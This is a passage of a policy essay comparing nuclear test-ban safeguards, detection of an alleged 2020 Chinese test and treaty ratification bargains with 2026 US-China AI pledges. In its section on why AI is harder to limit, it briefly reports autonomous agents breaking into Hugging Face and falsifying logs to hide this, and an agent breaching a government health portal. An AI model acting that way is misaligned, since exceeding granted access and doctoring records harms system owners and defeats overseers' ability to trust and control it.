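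Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared commercial satellite images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have tested elsewhere on the large site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving visible traces. No one has announced finding the radioactive particles or gases that would directly prove a nuclear explosion.

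Kitov, a seismologist, reprocessed the network's data for 21 to 23 June to look for weaker events. He compared the recordings with those of 76 earlier events in the region and found 30 candidates, 12 of them on 22 June, but analysts have not reviewed them. The official bulletin for the area listed only one event in those three days, a tremor too strong to be the alleged test. Most of Kitov's candidates occurred at hours that suggested mining or other industry, and the disputed 09:18 signal falls within those hours too. He identifies none of the candidates as a nuclear test. His work shows that a monitor has to rule out many small blasts and tremors before accusing anyone.

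American analysts have made such mistakes before, as in 1997, when the CIA initially mistook an earthquake for a Russian nuclear test. PISM suggests that this time they might have misread a large conventional explosion or a permitted subcritical experiment. It also takes the fact that members of Congress with access to the intelligence have not disputed it as a sign that the government has good sources. Their silence is weak evidence, but outsiders have little else with which to judge the secret part of the case.

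### Five years and seven months

The United States made its accusation public more than five and a half years after the alleged test. The detection lag may be shorter than that, because it ends when the other side becomes confident of a violation, even if it doesn't say so. The State Department had voiced suspicions about Chinese experiments as early as August 2019. PISM traces the intelligence assessments behind the charge to the Biden administration. If that is right, officials had formed at least a provisional view by January 2025.

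The delay may be partly because analysis improved in the meantime. Between 2021 and 2023 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives to learn what a hidden nuclear test would look like, and Rodgers and Bermudez think the results may have strengthened the case. Lori Dengler, writing for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), guesses that machine learning helped, because it has become much better at telling explosions from earthquakes. If either explanation is right, the research that Safeguard D called for made old data more useful, but only years later.

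Politics could also explain the timing. KRDO reported that a former senior official told CNN the government had declassified the information on the 2020 test, and a government can choose when to declassify. DiNanno spoke while Washington was seeking a new arms control agreement that would include China, and three months after President Trump's order to resume testing. The public evidence does not show how much each factor contributed.

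Whether detection comes in time also depends on how quickly a government can respond. If the United States had begun preparing a test on the day of the accusation, it could have carried one out between February 2028 and February 2029, according to its official estimate of how long a restart would take. That is about eight years after China's alleged test, and by then China could have turned what it learned into a working warhead. A government can respond faster in other ways, such as changing its deployments, but only if it trusts its evidence enough to act.

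By the Chiefs' standard, though, even a long delay may do little harm. Brumfiel reports that China had perhaps 200 warheads in 2019, has about 600 now and aims for 1,000 by 2030. PISM argues that China can expand its arsenal without new tests by building more warheads of designs it tested in the 1990s, although smaller or low-yield warheads might need testing. This growth has probably changed the military balance far more than one explosion of a few hundred tonnes could. It falls under Safeguard E, which covers wider intelligence on what rivals are building, rather than Safeguard D.

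### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the United States ran another experiment on decoupled explosions, in P Tunnel at the Nevada test site. NNSA (2026) reported that its crews used chemical explosives, which break neither the moratorium nor any treaty. They added radiotracers, which instruments can track, and measured ground motion, low-frequency sound, electromagnetic signals, gases and the weather.

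That range of instruments makes sense because decoupling mainly weakens the seismic signal. If some gas or an electromagnetic pulse still escapes, monitors can combine weak signs that would prove nothing on their own. The scientists will use the results to check their models and improve the software that detects explosions. The announcement didn't include the size of the charge, and findings from Nevada will need to be adjusted for the rock at Lop Nur.

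Safeguard D worked here much as its drafters intended. Officials suspected that a rival had found a way to evade detection, and they paid for research on that method without testing a nuclear weapon themselves. The agency also used the experiment as a warning. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, said, "You cannot evade American innovation." A rival might well be more cautious after hearing that, even if the experiment improves detection only slightly.

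### Old seismometers and missing analysts

The working network had a poorer record when the Congressional Research Service examined it in 2009. One of the Global Seismic Network's two main types of seismometer had been out of production for ten years, and failure rates for the other had tripled in that time. A 2004 report had found that the pool of scientists trained to work on such instruments had "dwindled to nearly zero". Low and erratic funding had interrupted the training of graduate students, and agencies had trouble replacing seismologists who retired. A Defense Science Board task force reported a shortage of analysts with nuclear weapons experience throughout the intelligence agencies.

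These complaints cover both halves of the old Safeguard D. They also fit General Power's doubt that the country would keep up its safeguards, since instruments and training are easy to postpone while nothing seems to be happening. Supporters of the test ban could reply that Congress had kept funding efforts to detect nuclear explosions. Both sides could be right if the money went to research and new equipment while maintenance and training fell behind.

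The record on research has been better since then. The experiments of 2021 to 2023 and of September 2026 show that the government still pays for new methods. The CTBTO now has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. But experiments in a tunnel do not replace worn-out seismometers in the field, and neither they nor the facility count shows whether the United States has enough analysts.

Kitov's work suggests that analysis may now limit detection at least as much as equipment does. In earlier trials of his method, analysts who reviewed its results found enough extra events to enlarge the CTBTO's bulletin by 50 to 70 per cent. The stations had recorded these events, which met the organisation's own criteria, but its routine processing had missed them. In 2020, a station recorded the disputed signal within minutes, but deciding what it meant took years. That work depends on the experienced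 people who were scarce in 2009.

### Staying alert, or finding a reason to leave

In China's case, the United States has not relaxed as the Chiefs feared it would. American officials voiced suspicions in 2019, kept studying them under presidents of both parties, and ran experiments on the method they believed China had used. Monitoring gave them a reason to stay alert even though it could not establish what had happened.

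People who want to end the moratorium can use the same evidence. Trump's promise to test on an equal basis depends on a claim about what other countries are doing, and DiNanno mentioned the promise immediately before describing the alleged Chinese tests. Trump gave his order three months before the public accusation, so the accusation cannot have prompted it, though the intelligence may have. Osugi finds the connection unclear. PISM thinks Washington may have meant to deter further Chinese tests, but also that suspected cheating could push the United States towards testing. So far, the United States has responded with a detection experiment and has not resumed nuclear tests.

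Doubts about monitoring have held up a treaty before. The earlier of the two treaties the Senate approved in 1990 dated from 1974, and it stalled there under President Reagan amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Approval took 16 years and came only after Washington had renegotiated the verification terms, with Soviet cooperation, to improve monitoring.

The full test ban would allow similar cooperation once it is in force. According to Osugi, the United States could then ask China for an explanation or request an inspection near the suspected site. China could also give notice of large chemical explosions to prevent misunderstandings. Member states would still make the final judgment on any event, so they would need their own analysts. These procedures might have settled the dispute between the two countries, but they are unavailable partly because neither country has ratified the treaty.

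Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that countries visit each other's test sites and agree on a definition of a nuclear test. If Washington insists on testing, they would accept an arrangement that allowed very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tonnes, under open monitoring. That would bring the rule closer to what the network can check, much as Kennedy's treaty left out underground tests. Cheating would be easier to detect partly because the arrangement would permit some tests that would otherwise count as cheating, including explosions in the range that the National Academies study considered useful for improving weapons.

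Clinton's Safeguard F dealt with a loss of confidence in American warheads. No version of the safeguards has an equivalent provision for uncertain evidence of foreign cheating. None specifies how sure analysts must be, who should challenge their conclusion, or which responses to try before leaving the treaty. Without such rules, when NORSAR cannot tell whether a tremor was a nuclear test, the president can cite it to justify either more research or a return to testing, depending largely on what the president already wants.

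## Whether safeguards cost more than they protect

Some advocates of disarmament worry that safeguards could leave a state better armed than if it had signed nothing. To get a treaty ratified, the state promises to test, build and spend, and it may then keep those promises. Whether this objection holds depends on what the state would have done anyway. American nuclear testing is the easiest place to start, because the government has published a full count of its tests.

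### Testing before and after the treaty

Burr and Montford write that the 1963 treaty helped both superpowers develop their arsenals "by making underground nuclear tests a routine event." From 1964 until testing ended in 1992, the United States carried out 683 tests of its own, about two-thirds of its total and all of them underground, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015).

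But the rise in underground testing came before the treaty. The official list gives one total for each year. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997) separates underground tests from the rest, and includes the Soviet Union:

| Year | US, above ground or under water | US, underground | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
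| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 9 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 17 |
| 1972 | 0 | 27 | 24 |
| 1978 | 0 | 19 | 31 |
| 1984 | 0 | 18 | 27 |

American underground testing peaked in 1962, the year before the treaty. From 1964 to 1970 it averaged 45 tests a year, about the same as in 1963. But Norris and Cochran (1994), in *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, attribute the record total in 1962 to a rush to test before a ban on open-air explosions. From 1951 to 1958 the country averaged about 24 tests a year in all environments. The pace after the treaty was therefore half that of 1962 but nearly double that of the 1950s, so critics and supporters can each choose a baseline that supports their case.

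Safeguard A, the promise of underground tests, probably did not speed testing up, though it may have helped keep the pace high for a few years. The number of tests fell from 39 in 1970 to 24 in 1971 and 11 in 1989, even though Safeguard A kept its original wording until 1990.

The Soviet Union is a useful comparison because its leaders had no Senate to win over. Soviet underground tests rose from one in 1962 to 19 in 1969, and the country tested more often than the United States every year from 1976 to 1984. Evidently, the rivalry and a treaty that left underground tests legal were enough to produce a large programme without a bargain over safeguards. But Soviet planners may have been responding partly to American tests that Safeguard A helped to sustain.

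The number of tests also doesn't measure fallout. By Norris and Cochran's figures, underground tests made up about four-fifths of American tests but only about a fifth of the total explosive force. The rest of the force came mostly from open-air tests before the treaty. Burr and Montford cite a US government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. If the Senate would have rejected the treaty without the safeguards, some of the benefit of ending American and Soviet fallout is due to the safeguards.

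### What the tests bought

Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, credited underground tests with the success of the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles. He said in 1971 that without the tests, the country's missiles would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets. According to the Congressional Research Service, he also claimed that testing since 1963 had shown fairly reliably how vulnerable American missiles were during launch and re-entry, and had given the United States a chance of building an effective missile defence.

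Walske was defending his own programme, and nobody can know what would have happened in the 1960s without the tests. But his claims are plausible, because a missile that has to fly past exploding interceptors needs electronics and warheads that can survive radiation.

These gains soon became less valuable. In 1972, within a year or so of Walske's claim, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each side to two defensive sites. The United States thereby gave up most of its chance of building a missile defence. Poseidon and Minuteman III lost some of their importance because the Soviet Union could now defend far fewer targets, although missiles that could get through defences would still be useful if Moscow abandoned the treaty.

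Advocates of disarmament could use Walske's list as evidence for their own side. Poseidon and Minuteman III each carried several warheads that could strike separate targets, which greatly increased the number of warheads the United States could deliver. If Walske was right that underground tests made these missiles so much better, the 1963 treaty left room for one of the largest steps in the arms race. But the treaty itself permitted those tests, and the military would have wanted them whether or not the Chiefs had listed them as a safeguard.

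The prospect of a limit can also prompt testing. In March 1976 the United States ran a series of high-yield tests before a 150-kiloton ceiling took effect on the 31st. No safeguard required these tests. As in the rush of 1962, they happened because the opportunity was known to be ending.

### A model of what votes cost

In 1987 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones wrote about the "lulling" and "stimulating" effects of arms control. Lulling is what the Chiefs feared in 1963 when they warned of euphoria. Stimulation is the opposite effect, in which a treaty leads a state to do more in areas the treaty doesn't restrict. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz cite Lynn-Jones to support the view that states expect some stimulation, and that agreements help them plan their defences as well as reduce their arms. They then use a mathematical model and two pairs of treaties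 to examine why some presidents accept more stimulation than others.

In the model, each politician judges military spending by a formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources spent on the military, and f is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of international influence multiplied by g, how much the politician values influence compared with consumption. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

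Suppose, with invented numbers, that both countries spend 25 per cent of their resources on the military. A politician with a g of 1 is content with that. If the rival stays at 25 per cent, a hawk with a g of 1.44 would like to spend 35 per cent, and a dove with a g of 0.64 would like to spend 15 per cent.

A dovish president has trouble convincing senators that an arms control treaty is safe. A treaty is safe only if the rival will comply, and the president knows more about that than most senators do. But a dove would want to cut arms anyway, so senators learn very little about the treaty's safety from the president's signature. They look instead to a hawkish colleague who knows the subject, and that colleague can ask for something in return for an endorsement, usually more military effort in an area the treaty does not cover.

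Other senators can learn from the hawk's endorsement even when it was won with concessions. In the model, the hawk would demand much more to endorse an unsafe treaty than a safe one, and other senators can see what was conceded. If the concessions are modest, they can infer that the treaty is probably safe. This is a better defence of bargaining than the need for political cover, because bargaining gives senators information as well as securing a vote.

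The model also supports the disarmament objection in one respect. Side payments offset part of the treaty's cuts, and a very dovish president may have to offer so many side payments that total military effort ends up higher than under a more moderate president. Voters hear about the treaty but may never notice the payments.

Kreps and colleagues count only the concessions presidents make beyond those needed to win the Joint Chiefs' support. Their measure therefore leaves out most of a package like the one in 1963, and the total concessions made for a treaty may be larger than the premium they describe.

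### SALT I and SALT II

President Nixon signed the two Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) agreements in 1972, the missile defence treaty and the Interim Agreement. The Interim Agreement limited new construction of long-range missiles for five years but allowed some modernisation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for three assurances: intelligence to check Soviet compliance, modernisation of US forces, and vigorous research and development. These resembled the monitoring, testing and laboratory safeguards of 1963.

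When the Chiefs and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, made a late demand for modernisation, the White House agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber and to increase other defence spending. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the administration had been "determined to do" these things anyway. He had reason to deny making concessions, but the dates support him on Trident, because Nixon had asked for extra money for it in the 1973 budget before he concluded the agreements. The Senate approved both agreements by 88 votes to 2.

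SALT I may have involved a larger concession than any that appeared in a budget. Kreps and colleagues write that the administration did not pursue a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, partly because the Chiefs would not support one. The military's influence may therefore have kept this kind of weapon, which Walske had credited to underground testing, out of the negotiations. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted such a ban. After the Senate's approval, the White House also purged the government's arms control agency, partly to please hawks, although the purge also suited its own inclinations.

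President Carter faced a harder bargain over SALT II, which he signed in June 1979. Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom colleagues trusted on defence, offered to support the treaty in return for a much larger defence budget. Carter had requested 3 per cent real growth, and Nunn and two colleagues wanted 4 to 5 per cent. Carter resisted for months before announcing about 4 per cent on 12 December. His clear reluctance to spend the money makes this better evidence than SALT I that a ratification bargain can add to military effort. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month and Carter withdrew the treaty, so the increase he had announced did not secure ratification as intended.

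In March, Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had written to Carter, urging him not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up arms that the treaty did not cover. The disarmament objection therefore had support in the Senate three decades before the Congressional Research Service said advocates might or might not hold it.

### New START

President Bush's Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. The Senate approved it unanimously, after little more than reassurance from the administration. President Obama's New START, signed with Russia in 2010, lowered the limit to 1,550.

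Obama promised $80 billion for nuclear modernisation when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010. After Republicans gained seats in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion and described the total as $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators that the treaty would not limit missile defence. The administration had designed much of the package for Republican Senator Jon Kyl, but he withdrew his support. Senator Bob Corker, another Republican, endorsed the treaty with the same promises, and the Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26.

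Obama accepted that the weapons complex needed modernising, but said the money was more than he would have preferred. A president bargaining for votes has reason to exaggerate how much he is conceding, so the bargain probably added somewhere between nothing and $85 billion to what he would have spent anyway.

Hawks could fairly say that Obama's spending promise started to fade within about a year of the New START vote. For fiscal 2012 Congress appropriated about $7.2 billion for weapons activities, less than the $7.6 billion the administration had planned. In February 2012 the administration postponed a new plutonium building at Los Alamos by at least five years. Later administrations spent far more than Obama had offered. The fiscal 2027 request of $27.4 billion is more than three times the yearly average he promised, before adjusting for inflation. New START expired in February 2026, so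 it can hardly explain that request. The condition of the factories and the growth of China's arsenal are more likely reasons.

### A treaty with few safeguards

The United States gave up biological weapons before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, without a bargain like that of 1963. In November 1969 Nixon ended the American offensive programme and kept only defensive research. The convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Senate approved it unanimously in 1974.

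The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it behind Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US government voiced suspicion in 1980 but could not prove it, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Detection took more than fifteen years and came largely through Pasechnik's defection.

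The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest case for paying for monitoring. A biological weapons laboratory gives off no seismic signal and can look like a vaccine plant, so the United States needed better intelligence than it had. The programme is weaker evidence for keeping the ability to restart an offensive programme. Nixon's government had concluded that biological weapons added little to a country with a nuclear arsenal, and an American anthrax stockpile would not have exposed the Soviet programme or treated people infected with Soviet anthrax. The Soviet programme was very dangerous, but it did not visibly change the military balance, perhaps because nuclear weapons still deterred the Soviet Union from using its biological weapons.

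### Prudence or preparation

Safeguards could do further harm if a rival mistook them for preparations to break the treaty. A crew ready to resume tests after a Soviet violation would look much like one ready to resume them by surprise. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, because in it the rival cannot foresee the payments and back out. They find that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending increases Carter and Obama offered.

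That suggests the Soviet and Russian governments regarded such spending as normal, but there is another explanation for their silence. The Soviet Union carried out 31 underground tests in each of 1978 and 1979, and a government that wants to stay free to build has little reason to complain when its rival uses the same freedom. Moscow did object to missile defence, which American hawks also wanted. When Russia signed New START in 2010, it declared that the treaty could last only if the United States did not build up its missile defences in ways that threatened Russian forces. Russia was apparently less worried about extra money for old warheads than about defences that might weaken its ability to retaliate.

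In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing and invited the United States to do the same. The United States carried out 14 tests in 1986, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. Safeguard A's commitment to "continuing" tests made the offer harder to accept, although the Reagan administration had its own reasons for testing and might well have refused anyway.

Giving up a capability may not reassure a suspicious rival either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. The defensive research the United States kept could have fed such doubts, but a government that assumes its rival is lying can treat almost anything as evidence. Secrecy makes this suspicion worse. In December 1993 Washington disclosed 204 unannounced nuclear tests. Norris and Cochran report that outsiders had already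 detected 111 of them. If Soviet monitors had also detected some, they would have known that the public count was too low, but not by how much.

### Treaties that were already in trouble

Comparing treaties cannot show what effect safeguards have, because presidents offer them mainly when ratification is in doubt. The Moscow Treaty needed almost none because a hawkish president had signed it while relations with Russia were good. When senators distrust a rival, they demand safeguards and also vote for more weapons. Treaties with expensive safeguards would therefore tend to coincide with high military spending even if the safeguards had no effect.

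Kreps and colleagues try to reduce this problem by pairing treaties with similar terms from similar periods, one signed by a Republican and one by a Democrat. The paired treaties still differ in other ways. Before New START, Russia had invaded Georgia and the Senate had become more partisan, and the treaty contained a new inspection system that gave senators more to examine. Four treaties are too few to separate these causes. The study also explains why some presidents concede more to win votes, not whether those concessions leave the world more heavily armed.

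Evidence from within each case is more informative. Nixon had requested Trident before SALT I, which suggests that the agreement added little. Carter resisted higher defence spending for months, which suggests that the bargaining over SALT II did add something, perhaps one percentage point to a year's growth in that spending. Testing continued at a steady pace from 1963 to 1970, which suggests that Safeguard A mostly protected an existing programme. On this evidence, the disarmament objection has merit, but safeguards usually add less than the headline promises imply.

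As the parties grow further apart, the model predicts that Democratic presidents will have to concede more to win ratification. Kreps and colleagues expect some to refuse and use executive agreements instead, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. That route avoids the concessions, but it also takes away hawks' best opportunity to demand safeguards.

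## What the United States and China have pledged on AI, and how it differs from a test ban

The United States and China have made their AI pledges less formally than even an executive agreement requires. By December 2026 they had made several, mostly in statements each government issued separately, and no president had sent any of them to the Senate.

The two governments use different names for the technology. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that he prefers "super intelligence", or SI, because "artificial means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Other American officials now use his term. A White House fact sheet, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term. The parallel list in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United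 States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) includes no such agreement and uses "AI".

### The pledges as of December 2026

- Human control of nuclear weapons (2024): Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the online defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026).
- A dialogue on AI (September 2026): The two governments agreed to exchange views on its risks and benefits. South China Morning Post (2026) reported in May that they would hold such talks. China's Commerce Ministry said that a first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next was due in November, but neither government appears to have announced that it took place.
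- A channel for AI incidents (September 2026): Each side would use it to alert the other when something goes seriously wrong.
- An exchange on testing (planned): On 10 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". His speech is the subject of *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
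- Human control of military AI (November 2026): Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

The understanding on military AI is the most ambitious of these pledges and the least certain. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Bessent also described it in two ways in one interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would break the broader version but perhaps not the narrower one.

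In his published remarks, Xi said more generally that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). A Hong Kong news site reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least minimal limits but had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, 2026). The public evidence for a specifically military pledge is therefore one American official's account.

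### Information, use and development

AI pledges differ from a test ban most in what a signer gives up. Under the dialogue, the incident channel and the exchange on testing, a signer gives up only information. War on the Rocks notes that the dialogue and channel would not restrain innovation or change the balance of power, and that they have no means of verification or enforcement. It classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to help rivals communicate and avoid accidental conflict.

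The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, a few weeks before they signed the test ban. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference. Unlike the test ban, the hotline did not limit what either side could do with its weapons.

Sharing information can still be risky, because a report of an AI incident may reveal what a model can do or where a company's defences are weak. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They also have to decide what to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents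 would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The 2024 nuclear statement and the Shenzhen understanding commit the signer to more, because they rule out a way of using AI. But the signer can still build anything, including weapons that could act without a human.

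A pledge to limit the development of AI itself exists only as a proposal. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She was asking for an American law, but a pledge would also need China to accept the same limits. Trump had said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

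The more a signer gives up, the more it needs safeguards. If China concealed an incident, the United States would be in roughly the same position as before the channel existed. If China let machines make decisions in a war, American commanders might be slower to act, but they would still have their own systems and could change their orders. If China secretly kept developing AI during a pause, the United States might fall behind after its own research teams had broken up.

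### The Chiefs' criteria applied to AI

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs judged the test ban by four criteria, namely Soviet leads, cheating, withdrawal and compensating advantages. The incident channel meets these criteria fairly easily. It restricts no research, and a state can leave it by ceasing to report. Russia did much the same in 2023, when it stopped sharing data on its forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement. Cheating would mean hiding an incident or reporting a false one. That could do harm if the other side treated silence as proof that nothing was wrong, a milder form of the euphoria the Chiefs feared. A few useful warnings would probably justify that risk.

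The Shenzhen understanding is harder to judge because a country might gain by cheating. Neither country would fall behind in technology by obeying it, and either could withdraw without notice because it has no text. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. If speed decides battles, a side that secretly removed humans from its decisions would have an advantage, and its rival might find out only once the fighting had begun. The advantage might be small, because a human can approve a machine's plan in seconds, but approval that quick would be little more than a formality.

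In return, the understanding might make an accidental war less likely. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. Human involvement only partly protects against such errors, since people can believe false reports too.

A mutual pause on development could fail the criterion on leads for either country, depending on its terms. Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year and that some people put the lead at two. If both countries stopped on the same day, the agreement would prevent China from catching up. If they instead agreed on a cap on AI capabilities, China could catch up while the United States stood still.

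Cheating would also matter much more than under the other pledges, at least if Trump is right that "whoever wins SI wins". A right to withdraw would be easy to include, but a country that had let its laboratories decline could not quickly benefit from it.

Supporters of a pause would therefore have to rely heavily on its compensating advantages. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people. Wang did not ask for a pause, but Ansari did in her response to his essay. If the danger is that great, avoiding it could justify a large military risk, much as the Chiefs let diplomatic gains offset technological losses in 1963.

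### Why AI is harder to limit than testing

Kennedy could promise to end atmospheric tests because the government controlled the bombs and the test sites. Private companies build the most advanced American AI, so a government may not know that it has something to report. According to VOA, during a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo points out that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

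AI has enormous civilian value, whereas nuclear explosions had very little, so a pause would be far more expensive than a test ban. Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). AI's civilian value also makes pledges about information or use easier to hedge, because companies will keep engineers and data centres busy for commercial reasons. The Nevada test site had no commercial customers, so it depended on public money to stay ready.

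Fast progress in AI makes a slow response more dangerous. The United States needs two to three years to prepare a simple nuclear test. By Trump's account, its lead over China in AI is no longer than that. War on the Rocks argues that great powers will be reluctant to accept any limits on AI development because innovation is rapid and the technology's military uses are uncertain.

AI activity also leaves weaker physical signs than a nuclear explosion. A data centre training a military model can look much like one doing ordinary business. It may also be outside the country that made the pledge, because Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power from data centres abroad.

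### What could replace the Senate vote

Trump needed no votes for the Shenzhen understanding, so sceptics had no opportunity like the one Senator Dirksen used to obtain Kennedy's letter.

Congress can also demand safeguards through the defence authorisation and appropriations acts it normally passes each year. Authorisation acts set military policy, and appropriations acts provide the money. An appropriations act began the nuclear testing moratorium in 1992, and a defence authorisation act created stockpile stewardship the following year. Congress could use such acts to require reports on an AI pledge, fund programmes that reduce its risks, or refuse money for systems that would break it.

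These acts have an advantage over the conditions that Democrats tried to attach to the test ban in 1999, because the House votes on them too and both chambers would share responsibility for the promise and its funding. Congress can also revise the requirements as AI changes, but a later Congress can drop them just as easily. Sceptics cannot use them to stop a pledge the president has already made. Their leverage comes from other things the president wants in the same bill.

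Two bills before Congress could provide material for AI safeguards. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, introduced both in June 2026, and Frudd describes them. The Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act aims to preserve human accountability and judgment in the armed forces. The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act aims to protect human skills as the forces adopt AI, much as Safeguard B aimed to preserve nuclear expertise. Both bills predate the Shenzhen understanding, and Congress had passed neither by late November. But Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes, and from January 2027 they will lead the committees that draft the defence bills.

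A president can also hedge without Congress. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At a press conference after the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to create joint safety mechanisms. He also said he would stop American companies from building data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed this with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. A president can drop such measures as quickly as he announces them, so they would do little to reassure a sceptical senator.

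### Who wants to hedge, and who objects

Bessent's position is closest to that of the generals who accepted a test ban with safeguards. In his November speech he defended cooperation but said that "we should harbour no illusions about the differences" between the two countries. He told CNBC that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. However, no one has promised to maintain the commercial lead he relies on, whereas in 1999 General Shelton could point to a list of programmes that the government had promised to maintain.

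Liao supports the Shenzhen understanding but has a doubt similar to General Power's. He told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A government could then formally keep its pledge while its officers lost the habit of judging for themselves. In China, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that officials on both sides should now put the two presidents' understandings into practice.

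Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He fears that officials will go on to concede more, whereas the Chiefs feared that the public would relax after a treaty. Neither had happened by December 2026. The United States had tightened its chip controls, and on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. But two or three months is too short to tell whether vigilance will last.

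The complaint that hedging feeds an arms race comes mainly from China. After discussing the new chip rules, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, told Global Times that the United States must take concrete steps to address the "negative factors" it had introduced. Chinese commentators generally believe that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent partly agrees, saying that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures.

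Chip controls are an awkward example of a safeguard. The Chiefs asked for measures to keep America's own programme strong, whereas export controls are meant to slow the rival's. American restrictions on chip sales to China also began years before the 2026 pledges, so the pledges can hardly have caused them. In September the United States excluded chip controls from its talks with China on AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). That protected the controls from being bargained away but left China's main grievance unaddressed.

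Ansari did not discuss hedging in her post, but her position conflicts with Bessent's. He wants American laboratories to keep advancing because he thinks that protects the country, while she thinks their advance is the danger. His hedge is compatible with a hotline or a rule on military use, but not with a pause, which would require the laboratories to stop advancing.

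## What capability a state would keep under an AI pledge

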